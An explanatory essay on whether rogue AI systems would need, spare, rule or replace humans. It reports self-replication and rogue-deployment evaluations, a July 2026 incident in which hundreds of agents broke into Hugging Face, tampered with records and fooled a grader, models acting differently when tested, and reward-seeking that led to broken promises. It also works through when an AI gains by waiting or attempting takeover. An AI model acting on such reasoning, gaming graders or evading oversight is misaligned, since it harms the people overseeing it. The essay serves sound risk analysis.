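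If Butler was right, a rogue AI would have a stake in human society, but only for as long as it needed people. His comparison of people to livestock is also limited reassurance, because a sheep farmer who takes good care of his flock still sells it for meat.

### What people still supply

An AI model is a large file of numbers that does nothing until a computer runs it. Running it takes specialized chips, electricity, cooling, and somebody to replace the parts that fail. A system acting independently would also need money and an account with a company that rents out computers, and such companies often check who their customers are.

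People supply nearly everything AI systems depend on today. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes current AI agents as "resource-dependent" because they can't continue without the computing time and tools that a human operator provides. An agent that earned its own money and reliably turned it into computing time would no longer depend on any one user. Some people have already set agents to work at trading and freelance jobs.

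Such an agent would still need people, but not any particular person. Its former operator could no longer stop it by closing an account, but it would need paying customers, a working electricity grid and technicians in the data centre. Similarly, a criminal business with thousands of customers can lose any one of them but can't do without the economy they belong to. Escaping from a developer is therefore much easier than doing without people, and an AI system could do it many years earlier.

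### Whether an agent could keep itself running today

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the skills a system would need to copy itself across the internet without help. In 11 of these tests, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They did best at simplified versions of the early steps, such as getting money and renting computers, and worse at copying themselves onto the new machines and keeping their access.

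AISI thought these models were unlikely to succeed in the real world, where a system would have to complete every step in order, undetected. A system with a 60% chance of completing each of four steps would complete all four about 13% of the time.

In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also concluded that agents could not yet operate on their own for long periods, partly because they reliably failed at longer tasks. That reason soon looked dated. By June METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, was describing agents that finished software projects that would take a human expert days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check.

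In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to the most capable models they were using internally, so that it could assess whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not make it highly robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that the agents could not have hidden a sizeable rogue deployment from a company that was actively investigating, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. They were much better at engineering than at strategy and stealth.

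The evidence on motive was mixed. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions in order to finish, or to look as though they had. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain lasting power.

An incident that summer fits the same description. During a test at OpenAI, about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Lo and Zhao note in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) that much of the agents' activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. This was a serious loss of control, but the agents seem to have been pursuing a grade rather than an independent existence.

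*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), an October review, found that two studies of self-copying gave conflicting evidence. Neither showed a system sustaining itself without human help through a realistic series of obstacles. Both studies date from 2025, however, and METR had predicted in the spring that sturdier rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible within months. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. The limits that METR found in March have probably loosened since.

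### Doing without people altogether

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, proposed a much more demanding milestone in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, in January 2026. By her definition, AI systems are self-sufficient if they, together with their chips, factories, power stations and robots, could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died.

To keep running without people, AI systems would have to maintain the grid and the buildings that house them, and replace whatever wore out. To grow, they might at first rewrite their own software so that more copies fitted on the same machines. Eventually they would need new machines, and so would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new power stations. When they could do without people depends on what people have handed over as well as on what AI can do. If AI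 systems were clever enough to run a power station but people still ran them all, and those people stopped, the systems might not learn to run one before the power failed.

Cotra thought a self-sufficient AI population was possible within five years and more likely than not within ten. She chose this milestone partly because AI systems that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would destroy themselves too.

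*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the American policy research organization RAND, reached a similar conclusion by examining whether an AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, disease or deliberate warming of the climate. The researchers thought this would be immensely difficult, because people are numerous, adaptable and spread over most of the planet, but they could not rule it out. They thought the AI would need, among other abilities, to keep operating without human maintainers. Killing everyone would probably take a long time, and the engineers who ran the AI's power supply might well die long before the last survivors on remote islands.

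An AI that wants to keep running therefore has a strong reason not to try to wipe out humanity too early. It has much less reason to avoid smaller disasters. A war that killed a tenth of humanity could leave plenty of engineers alive, and a system that expected this would lose little by starting one.

Cotra also expects a period when nobody can be sure whether AI systems are self-sufficient, because robots will be doing most of the work while people still do a few odd jobs whose importance is unclear. An AI would face the same uncertainty, and if it wrongly concluded that it could manage without people, it could not undo the mistake. It would therefore have a reason to wait for some time after it probably could manage without them.

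### A stake that shrinks by degrees

In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra divided the route to independence into stages. An industry reaches *adequacy* when machines could produce at least some output without people. It reaches *parity* when losing the machines would do more damage than losing the people. It reaches *supremacy* when output would rise if the people left, as in chess, where a human partner now only slows the computer down. Farming has not even reached adequacy. Tractors and harvesters have multiplied what a farmer can grow, but they would stand idle without farmers.

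These stages roughly measure an AI population's stake in people, which is the output it would lose if people vanished. It would lose all of its output today, nearly all just after adequacy, and none at supremacy. The lone taker in the village was better off sparing it if he valued next year's dollar at 56 cents or more. If ruining the village cost him only a quarter of his regular income, that threshold would rise to 80 cents. Ruining human society could likewise become worthwhile for an AI population well before people were useless to it.

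### Ten years or fifty

The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, thinks Cotra's forecast is far too early. In their 2026 debate in the magazine Asterisk, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the two put very different odds on the same event.

| | Cotra | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sufficient AI within 10 years | more likely than not | not plausible |
| Within 20 years | – | less than 10% |
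| Middle estimate | within 10 years | 50 years |
| Never | – | 10 or 20% |

Much of their disagreement is about robots. Lee argued that the human hand is still far ahead of any machine, because it has many touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force to something fragile. Cotra thought that robots are limited more by their AI than by their hardware, as she believes self-driving cars once were. If so, better AI would make the robots that factories already produce much more useful.

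Lee was more worried about repair. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need mending after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. He also gave an example of how slowly good machines can spread. Six years earlier, he had written about small delivery robots that used the pavements of a university campus, and thought they would soon be everywhere. The company is now far bigger, but its robots are still not everywhere.

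AI systems may also depend on people for knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thought that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan each know how to keep a particular machine from going wrong. Cotra replied that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI on that knowledge, since chip factories can't keep up with demand. She also expects future systems to be good at working things out by trial and error.

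How soon there could be enough robots depends heavily on how many are needed. Suppose factories make 10,000 humanoid robots this year, roughly the scale Cotra had in mind, and double their output every year. After ten years they will have made about 10 million. That might be enough for Cotra, who spoke of needing millions. Lee had in mind 100 million or a billion, and making 100 million would take about 14 years at this pace. Lifespan matters just as much. About 5 million robots would be working in the tenth year if each lasted a year, but only about 100,000 if each lasted a week.

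Lee would not accept that the doubling has started. He would count from when somebody builds a robot with all the abilities of a human worker, and then allow 10 to 20 years for manufacturing. He also expects companies to prefer cheap specialized machines that do 99% of a job, with a person doing the rest, which would leave people indispensable.

Cotra's forecast rests only partly on humanoid robots. She thinks very capable AI might direct laboratory research that produces tiny self-copying machines, more like bacteria than factories. Lee didn't dismiss this, but thought it could take decades. He compared it to flight, where engineers have built airliners but still can't make a bird that lands on a branch.

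Lee's case relies on the history of physical technology, which is a good guide if AI does not greatly speed up engineering. Cotra expects that it will. The sidewalk robots aren't evidence either way, because human engineers developed them at a human pace. Lee and Cotra agreed on what to watch over the next few years, including how many humanoid robots are built in factories, how much they cost and how easy they are to repair.

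### Needing some people but not most

An AI population doesn't need robots if it can get people to do the physical work. Cotra described workers who wear head cameras and take instructions from an AI through earpieces. They would need no special training, because the AI would have the expertise. Lee agreed this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, though he hoped people would refuse to live that way.

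Cotra thought that thousands of workers might be enough in a heavily automated economy. Lee thought it would take far more, probably tens of millions, because the jobs that machines can't finish, such as clearing a jammed digger at a mine in Chile or climbing a telephone pole, are spread all over the world.

Cotra guessed that today's AI systems also need tens of millions of people. Thirty million would be less than 0.4% of humanity. Those people rely on farmers, doctors, teachers and many others, so an AI needs a society several times larger than that workforce. But depending on 30 million skilled workers and their suppliers gives an AI no reason to care what happens to a country that has neither. Gangs are similarly indifferent to districts where they do no business.

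As AI systems come to need fewer people, those people also become easier to control. Nobody could secretly coerce 30 million workers. Cotra pointed out that once AI systems need only thousands or hundreds of people, a small group of frightened or willing helpers might be enough. She wants someone to work out how many people could die today without affecting the AI systems, and to track that number over time.

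### Why need alone does not produce kindness

Butler assumed that machines that needed people would treat them well. In November 2026, the economist Andrew Lo and his colleague Chaoyi Zhao tested this assumption with a model of natural selection among AI systems. Like parasites, these systems need not plan anything.

Lo and Zhao group AI systems into lineages that share a design and computing equipment. Each system either spends part of its resources serving people, which Lo and Zhao call aligned behaviour, or spends everything on copying itself. Occasionally a shock, such as a software failure or a loss of power, hits a whole lineage at once. People then repair some of the systems, and systems may also be able to repair themselves.

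Suppose one lineage of AI systems keeps hospitals running. More people survive, and they can repair more machines. But if they repair every lineage's machines, the helpful lineage's rivals get the same benefit without doing any of the work, and they grow faster. The four takers in the village had the same problem, since each of them bore only part of the damage he did. Helpfulness spreads only if people favour the systems that helped them when they decide what to repair. A helpful lineage then gives up some growth in normal times but recovers better from shocks.

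Let *p* be the chance of a shock in each generation of AI systems, which lasts between three months and a year. Let *c* be the share of its resources that a system gives up by helping. People repair a helpful system with probability *q* and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − *q*, so *q* = 1 means perfect judgement and *q* = ½ means they repair at random. Finally, *h* is the lineage's ability to repair itself, as a fraction of what human repair would do for it. If people give no rewards except repair, the share of helpful behaviour that lets a lineage grow fastest is

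*A* = *p* / *c* − (1 − *p*) × [(1 − *q*) + *h*] / (2*q* − 1)

with *A* = 0 whenever the right-hand side is negative. Lo and Zhao illustrate it with a 2% chance of a shock and a cost of 10%. Their formula then gives these shares:

| Self-repair (*h*) | *q* = 100% | *q* = 95% | *q* = 90% | *q* = 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 15% | 8% | 0 |
| 10% of human repair | 10% | 4% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% of human repair | 0.4% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

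AI systems that can't repair themselves at all depend on people completely, yet they do nothing helpful unless people's judgement is right more than about 86% of the time. Even if people's judgement is perfect, helpful behaviour disappears once self-repair reaches about 20% of what human repair provides. Systems can therefore stop being helpful while they still get most of their repairs from people. Other values of *p* and *c* would move both thresholds, and Lo and Zhao warn that these quantities are hard to estimate.

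In the model, AI systems can become less dependent on people in two ways. A lineage may spend resources on its own repair capacity, and once that protects it better than helping people does, the fastest-growing lineages switch to self-repair abruptly and completely. Or the AI population may outgrow the number of people available to repair it, so that each system gets less human help and has less reason to earn it. People can also weaken the arrangement by failing to check which systems deserve help. Checking takes effort and everyone benefits from the result, so each person is tempted to leave it to others.

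Butler was right about one thing in this model, which is that AI systems can't drive the human population to zero if they cannot repair themselves at all. As people die off, repairs stop, shocks shrink the AI population, and the harm eases until people recover. Self-repair removes this protection, much as durable spores let a parasite survive without a living host. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations with some self-repair, identical except for when the shocks came, and people came out ahead within ten human generations in 52% of them.

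The model assumes that every unhelpful system harms people, but an AI that kept to itself would not. The model also leaves out what may be the biggest difficulty, because its systems cannot look ahead.

### Good behaviour while waiting

An AI that can plan will consider its future needs as well as its present ones. If it expects to be self-sufficient in ten years and has aims that people would oppose, it has good reason to behave well until then. In the meantime, it would want the power grid to work, chip factories to expand, and wars to be avoided.

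A rogue AI would also have a reason to shorten its dependence on people by helping to automate mines, power stations and chip factories. Cotra expects companies to race to automate these things anyway because it will make them money, so the AI's help would not give it away.

Suppose one of ten AI systems would turn against people once it no longer needed them, and the other nine never would. If all ten behave perfectly for five years while they still need people, an observer who knew the odds at the start will have learned nothing about which one would turn. The FDLR's years of relative restraint in Basile were a similarly poor guide to what the same men would do once they could no longer tax the villagers.

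A gang that has spared its neighbourhood's shops for twenty years will probably always need shopkeepers, so its past behaviour is usually a fair guide to its future behaviour. A similar record of restraint by an AI would deserve less weight the closer the AI came to being able to operate without people.

Testers could in principle make an AI believe that it no longer needed people, and then watch what it did. But AISI has found a few cases in which models noticed that they were being tested and acted differently. An AI good at waiting until it could do without people would probably also be good at spotting such a test.

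A serious objection to this argument is that waiting helps an AI only if it lasts. Developers often replace a model within a year or so. If a model has an even chance each year of staying in use, its chance of lasting ten years is about one in a thousand. Unless its successors or some escaped copies share its aims, it gains almost nothing by waiting. It can act early, when people can probably still stop it, or not act at all. METR recorded agents cheating on the tasks they were given, which looks more like short-sightedness than patience.

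That objection is reassuring about models their developers control, but much less so about an endemic population of rogue AIs, because those would be the systems nobody had managed to retire.

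## How bounded, unbounded and alien goals affect restraint

An AI system that needs people has something to lose by harming them, but this restrains the system only if the loss matters enough to it. Two rogue AIs that depend on the same power stations could behave very differently if one was content with a small regular income and the other would take any risk for a chance at everything.

### What a goal is for and how much is enough

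Every goal has an object, the thing the system wants, and a shape, how much each further unit of that thing is worth to it. *Bounded* and *unbounded* describe the shape. A goal is bounded if there is a limit to how much value any outcome can have, however much of the object it contains, and unbounded if there is no limit. A goal can be bounded even if more is always better, as long as each unit adds less than the one before and the total value never passes the limit.

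A goal is alien if it aims at something hardly any human wants for its own sake. The usual example is an AI's goal of making paperclips.

Any object can go with any shape:

| | A little is enough | No amount is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar object | a couple who want to pay off their mortgage | a tycoon who wants to be richer every year |
| Alien object | an AI that wants one particular file to go on existing | an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible |

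The AI that wants to keep its file is much stranger than the tycoon but much easier to satisfy. A bounded goal can still be huge, though, such as turning exactly one planet into paperclips.

### Different goals, the same means

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro asked what a robot would do if its only goal was to play good chess. More computing power would improve its play, so it would have a reason to acquire computing power and the money to buy it, by theft if necessary. It would also have a reason to stop people from changing its goal or switching it off, since it couldn't play chess while off. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the name *instrumental convergence* for the idea that AI systems with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, because those help with almost anything. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* also lists better reasoning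 and better technology among these intermediate goals.

The argument shows that most goals give an AI a reason to gather resources and stay switched on, but the reason can be weak. The AI with its file, for example, needs only enough money to rent a little storage. There are also exceptions, such as a system that wants above all to do what its operators ask and to stop when they tell it to.

Because of instrumental convergence, a rogue AI's final goal would be hard to infer from its crimes. A system that aimed to make paperclips and one that aimed to get rich would both steal money, break into computers and avoid discovery. They might behave alike for years and differ only in what they did once they had enough resources.

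### A small payment or a gamble on everything

Suppose an AI is certain to get 1 unit of what it wants if it deals peacefully with people. If it tries to take over instead, it has a 1% chance of getting 1,000 units and otherwise gets nothing. Its choice depends on how much it values units beyond the first.

| How the AI values units | Peace | Takeover attempt | It prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equally, without limit | 1 | 10 | the attempt |
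| All equally up to 500, then not at all | 1 | 5 | the attempt |
| All equally up to 100, then not at all | 1 | 1 | neither |
| Only the first | 1 | 0.01 | peace |

A limit on how much the AI wants therefore helps only if it is low enough. At these odds, any AI that has a use for more than 100 units does better by gambling.

An AI with an unbounded goal can also prefer peace. Suppose 1 unit is worth 1 point to it, 3 units are worth 2 points, 7 units are worth 3, and so on without limit, with each new point taking twice as many extra units as the last. Then 1,000 units are worth about 10 points, and a 1% chance of getting them is worth about 0.1, a tenth of what peace offers. This AI would take the gamble only if the prize were at least about 10³⁰ units. So whether a goal is strictly bounded matters less than how fast extra units lose value over the range a takeover could add.

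The AI that wants a single unit chooses peace because peace is certain. If it thought that people had a 5% chance of breaking their word and that a takeover had a 99% chance of success, it would choose the takeover, even though people were already willing to give it everything it wanted. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, by the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, calls this *outcome enforcement*. The problem is worse if the AI wants something to last. If there is a 1% chance each year that someone deletes the AI's file, the file has only a 37% chance of surviving for a century. A takeover that made the file safe for good would be the better choice if it had more than a 37% chance of success.

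An unbounded goal can favour patience instead. The AI that values every unit equally should not attempt a takeover with a 1% chance of success if it expects its chances to reach 50% in ten years. Even if it has only one chance in ten of lasting that long, waiting has an expected value of 50 units, compared with 10 for acting now.

### Making AI systems cautious

If shape matters this much, developers could try to choose it. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems so that extra money and computing power are worth less and less to them, and then paying them to cooperate. The recommended shape gives wealth of *w* dollars a value of

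*u* = 1 − e^(−*w* / 100)

This rises towards 1 but never reaches it, so owning the universe is worth hardly more than owning $1,000. If an AI with these values thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over, an attempt is worth about 0.5 to it. If it also thinks there is a 51% chance that people will pay what they have promised, a promise of *x* dollars is worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−*x* / 100)). This equals 0.5 when *x* is 100 × ln 51, or a little over $393, so an offer of $394 is enough. Spread over time at an interest rate of 10%, that is about 10 cents a day. An AI that valued every dollar equally would need an offer of most of the universe.

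The payment can be tiny because a 51% chance of being paid is better than a 50% chance of a successful takeover. If the AI thought its takeover was even slightly more likely to succeed than people were to pay, no sum would persuade it, because the value of any payment to the AI is capped at 1. The proposal allows for this limit and is meant for AI systems powerful enough to be dangerous but not sure of winning.

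An AI can also be too cautious. A much more cautious AI would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than accept a 51% chance of $394. This failure is encouraging for the comparison between rogue AIs and criminals, because the AI would be acting as a petty thief, and societies already know how to live with petty thieves.

A more serious problem is that developers can offer only small gambles in training, and nobody can safely test what an AI does with a real chance to take over the world. *Risk-Averse AIs* reports early experiments in which caution learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to enormous ones. Another problem is that an AI that already had large ambitions and understood that it was in training might only pretend to be cautious. A reader of Forethought's newsletter, which discussed the proposal, also objected that paying weaker systems to behave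 would remove the warning that an early, failed rebellion would give. The reply was that a paid AI could give that warning itself by revealing that it was misaligned. That would do less damage, but people would probably take a confession in a laboratory less seriously than an attack.

Extreme caution could make an AI dangerous even if its goal is familiar. An AI that cares only about human welfare and is extremely averse to the worst outcomes might try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a tiny chance of a future full of suffering. *Risk-Averse AIs* raises this case and advises against combining such caution with a goal of simply maximizing welfare. Paying the AI would help, since it could use the money to soften any disaster, but would not completely solve the problem.

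### Giving AI systems what they want

Another approach is to satisfy the AI's goals that are easy to satisfy, rather than change them. People who have to steal to eat will mostly steal, and Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* uses hunger as its analogy. If an AI wanted a perfect score for each task, its developers could record one in a calculation that never changed the model in use. They would promise to keep doing this as long as they didn't catch the AI undermining their control. An AI with no other unwanted goals would then have reason to rebel only if its chance of success was higher than its confidence that the developers would keep their promise.

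The proposal is less likely to work if the AI also has a hidden goal that takes many resources to satisfy. Rulers who feed their subjects sometimes find that the subjects have more energy for revolt. Similarly, an AI that was 90% interested in its score and 10% interested in power might, once it had its score, have only power left to pursue. An AI whose goal is easy to satisfy is also easy to bribe. Another AI, or a person trying to seize power, could promise it a high score in return for help. *Risk-Averse AIs* gives a partial answer: a cautious AI would trust developers with a record of delivering promised rewards more than it would trust a stranger.

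Finding out what an AI wants is hard. When Redwood Research tried the procedure on Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by Anthropic, the model mostly denied having wants of its own. In one of two attempts it reluctantly chose a donation to charity, which the experimenter made. The model may have had no wants that were cheap to satisfy, or it may have thought that admitting to them would look bad.

Both proposals need a developer who can reward the AI and can also withhold the reward. Nobody would be rewarding a rogue AI. If it had learned to be cautious, it might stay cautious after escaping, and would then prefer small, safe thefts to a takeover that could easily fail. But an AI that had been motivated only by its perfect scores would no longer have a reason to behave well.

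### What criminals want

Criminals mostly want money, status and safety, all of which depend on other people. Money is worth having because other people will exchange things for it. Status is other people's opinion of them. Safety depends on allies, doctors and the people who run the water supply. A drug trafficker who killed everyone else on Earth could take any mansion he wanted, but he would have no one to work for him or fear him.

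Even an insatiable criminal therefore needs a society that works to some extent. So do most of the rulers Cowen had in mind when he doubted that stationary bandits always want revenue, since a ruler who wants power needs subjects. The exceptions are people who want humanity to end, like those in Torres's classification.

Most people are also cautious about large gambles. A second fortune is worth much less to someone than the first, and gambling for it can lose him his freedom or his life. *Risk-Averse AIs* suggests that this caution is a large part of why people so rarely try to take over the world.

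Caution keeps a gangster from betting everything on a coup, and if he won one anyway, his goals would still give him a use for the people he had defeated. An alien goal may lack this second safeguard. People are part of what a gangster wants, whereas an AI that wants paperclips would need them only for their labor, and only until machines could do their work. This depends on what the goal is about, not just on how strange it is. An AI that wanted as many people as possible to speak Latin would have an alien goal, but it would need a great many living people.

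### What the agents at OpenAI were after

Nobody has found an AI whose goal is to make paperclips. The most detailed evidence of what current AI systems pursue when they misbehave comes from the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages to one another and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

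According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI was testing whether agents could exploit flaws in software, and each agent had to submit a hidden piece of data as proof of success. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat and found other agents doing the same. Within hours they could work out the right answer to any of their tasks.

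The agents could have submitted the answer and received full marks. But they believed the scorer would also read the record of their work and fail any agent that had obtained the answer improperly. OpenAI's scorer made no such check. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool the imagined check, and attacked another company partly to learn how it worked.

The investigators had AI models classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, 89 in finding solutions or other agents' attempts, and 66 in gaining shared tools or passwords. The main motive was understanding the scorer for about 60 agents and finding solutions or earlier attempts for about 30. METR warned that it had not had time to check these classifications closely and that the two main motives were often hard to separate. Its list of motives does not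 include money or harming Hugging Face.

Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task. One agent's reasoning ended with "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part, and a third vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access because it amounted to manipulating a person. Such scruples rarely changed what the agents did, and a search of the records found between three and six agents that even considered alerting a human. However, Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. When they doctored their records, they were trying to fool the automatic scorer.

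The incident gives instrumental convergence some support. While pursuing good marks on a test, the agents collected passwords and access that they had no definite use for. But some agreed to end their own runs early so that others could learn from the result. One of these still had a very large budget but reasoned that its own chances were probably almost gone. For that agent, staying switched on was useful only as a means to something else.

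The simplest account of such systems does not easily explain these sacrifices. According to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a system whose only goal is a high score on its current task has no reason to protect other copies of itself, and would report them if that raised its score. The agents at OpenAI helped one another to their own detriment, and METR saw no sign of agents leaving the work to others. The goal of a high score explains the break-in better than it explains how well the agents cooperated.

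Anthropic has reported similar cases, according to METR, in which agents escaped their test environments to cheat on tasks. In July, The Decoder reported METR's call for independent investigations of such motives.

### Wanting a high score

When a grader rewards what the developers want, an agent that does what the grader rewards behaves exactly like one that does what the developers want. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, distinguished these two kinds of agent in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026).

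Researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy learned that its grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers taught this through training because a capable model might recognize a statement in its instructions as a test. They then gave each copy a task it could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

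| Share that broke the promise | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The models were versions of o3, which OpenAI released in 2025, taken from a training run that aimed to improve ability and included no safety training. Late in that run, the model's honesty depended mostly on what it believed would earn a good mark. Across 14 coding tests, it also sided with the grader more as training went on, while its preferences between other authorities changed little. Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. In an open model called gpt-oss-120b, it raised the average shift towards whatever the grader supposedly preferred from 33 percentage points to 86.

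This doesn't show that the models AI companies release mostly seek high scores, because those models do get safety training. It also doesn't show that such a model's final goal is a high score, because Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it seeks approval for its own sake or to protect some other goal.

A system that wanted a high score for its own sake would have neither a criminal's stake in society nor a wish to destroy it. The score a program gives its work doesn't fall when shops close or rise when the country prospers, so the system would lose nothing by damaging the economy, provided that the computers kept running until its work was scored. It would also gain nothing from human suffering as such. Any harm would be a by-product, as paralysis is for the polio virus. The agents attacked Hugging Face because they thought it might hold clues, and they would presumably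 have left it alone if they had known how the scorer worked.

Developers can use this while they control the grader. The late version of o3 mostly kept its promise when it believed that honesty would be rewarded. But a rogue AI has, almost by definition, escaped its graders. Højmark and colleagues point out that the approval such a system was tracking then no longer exists, and nothing holds its behaviour to what its developers intended.

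Redwood Research suggests that an escaped AI that had been seeking high scores might act as though it were still in training, fall back on other motives, or reflect on its situation and adopt a new goal. The last possibility worries Redwood most, because an escaped AI has already put itself in opposition to its developers and has a reason to hide what it did. If even one copy adopted an ambitious, long-term goal, it would also have a reason to persuade other copies to share it. A copy that wanted only a high score would have much less reason to recruit others, so a population of rogue AIs that began by seeking high scores might not continue to do so.

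## Whether a powerful AI would rule people, trade with them or replace them

A rogue AI with large ambitions would eventually want things that people own, such as metals, land and power stations. It might buy them, demand a share every year, or take everything and get rid of the owners. Olson's theory of bandits implies that even a very strong bandit often has reason to leave its victims something. Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi who also wrote the study of the American Mafia's internal courts, applies that theory to AI in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026).

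He uses "superintelligence" to mean AI whose abilities far exceed those of the best humans. The one in his model gives no weight to human welfare. Its goal is to make paperclips, and it needs zinc that people own.

### Four ways of getting zinc

Suppose people can still punish the AI by fining it, cutting its electricity or taking away its internet access. The AI can buy zinc or steal it. If it steals, people will punish it only if they would lose less by doing so than by putting up with the theft. The AI therefore buys the zinc if it expects punishment and steals it if it doesn't. Thompson concludes, much as Becker did about burglars, that people might sensibly tolerate some harm from such an AI because stopping all of it would cost too much.

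Suppose the AI is too strong for any government to punish, but equally strong AI systems control the neighbouring areas. People can move and take their skills with them, but not the ore, so only some of their zinc production moves too. An AI that takes everything will lose these people for good, so it may settle for what Thompson calls skimming, which leaves them enough to make them stay. The possibility of leaving restrains the AI only if a neighbouring AI takes less. Thompson has to assume that it does, perhaps because it has less use for zinc.

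If there is nowhere to flee to, the AI becomes Olson's stationary bandit, and Thompson's condition for restraint is the patience condition from the village. With *S* for the proceeds of seizing everything at once, *T* for the regular yearly share, *s* for yearly income after a seizure and *d* for the discount factor, the AI spares people if

*d* × (*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

Thompson expects an AI to be patient, because it can keep backups of itself and has no natural lifespan. That may be true of an AI nobody can threaten, but one that people are hunting can't count on surviving another year. Thompson accepts that even a patient AI might enslave people, and argues that it would then give them food, education and medical care to the extent that this raised their output.

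In Thompson's remaining case, the AI has no interest in the future of the people it robs because it gets only one chance to take zinc from them. This might happen if many AI systems have insecure control over the same population. He borrows the solution from research by the economist Peter Leeson on bandits in precolonial west central Africa. People mine only enough zinc for their own use, so there is hardly anything to steal. An AI that wants more has to pay in advance, and people then deliver what they owe, because otherwise the AI would take the little they have. If the zinc is worth 10 to the AI and ignoring people is worth 6, it will pay in advance as long as it values zinc delivered later at least 60% as much as zinc delivered now.

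Thompson calls this the bleakest case, but by his payoffs people do better in it than under the AI that taxes them forever, because they receive everything they would gain from ordinary trade. This result depends on the model's assumption that the AI can't force anyone to work. Thompson discusses slavery only for an AI with a lasting interest in its victims, but any AI that no government could resist could presumably make miners dig without paying them.

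Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires that people can't punish the AI, that they have nowhere to go, and that the AI cares little about the future. Some researchers have proposed building AI systems that care only about the near future, since these would have less reason to gather power or resist shutdown. Thompson warns that this could backfire, because a powerful AI of this kind would plunder like a roving bandit. Both could be right, since short-sightedness may make an AI less likely to become powerful but more destructive if it does.

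### When the village is worth more empty

Patience protects people only if *s* is smaller than *T*, so that plunder leaves the AI poorer in later years. Thompson assumes this in his ranking of the payoffs. His main reason is that people who have lost everything won't bother to mine much more zinc. That is a good reason if the AI can get zinc only from people, but an AI with enough machines could mine it itself.

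In the village, the taker could seize 50 at once or collect 25 a year. However patient he was, he would have seized the 50 if he could then have earned 25 a year elsewhere. An AI that could earn 30 a year by farming the village's land with its own machines would have even less reason to spare it. By Thompson's inequality, the AI would spare the village only if its discount factor were at least (50 − 25) / (50 − 30), or 1.25, and a discount factor can't be higher than 1.

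The AI could gain by replacing the villagers even if it were a worse farmer. When it takes half their harvest, they grow 50 and it collects 25. If it farmed the land itself, it would grow only 30 but keep all of it.

Patience can even make things worse. If the AI first had to spend 100 on machines, clearing the village would cost it a net 50 in the first year and bring in 30 a year afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.9, it values this plan at 220 and its regular share at 250, so it leaves the villagers alone. With a discount factor of 0.95, the plan is worth 520 and the regular share 500, so it clears them out. In this example, the far-sighted AI that Thompson hopes for is more dangerous than a short-sighted one.

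The villagers might be able to make a better offer. If they hold back because they lose half of anything extra they grow, a fixed rent would remove the problem, and they might grow the full 100. With a rent of 60, they would keep 40, more than they keep now. The AI would spare them if its discount factor was at least (100 − 60) / (100 − 30), or about 0.57. Thompson similarly suggests that an AI might do better by committing itself to a fixed tax schedule or a cap on its share.

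This has two problems. Nobody could hold the AI to its promise once it saw how much the villagers could grow. The villagers also need to keep enough to live on. If they grow 100 a year and need 20, they can pay at most 80, so once the AI could earn 80 a year from the land by itself, no rent would save them. Cotra and Lee disagreed about when AI systems might be able to farm, mine and build that well.

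### Comparative advantage

In a footnote, Thompson gives a reason why an AI might want people's work even if it were better than them at everything. Its attention would be worth more spent on designing tiny machines, for example, than on mining, so it would do better to leave the mining to people. This is the principle of comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo made famous in 1817.

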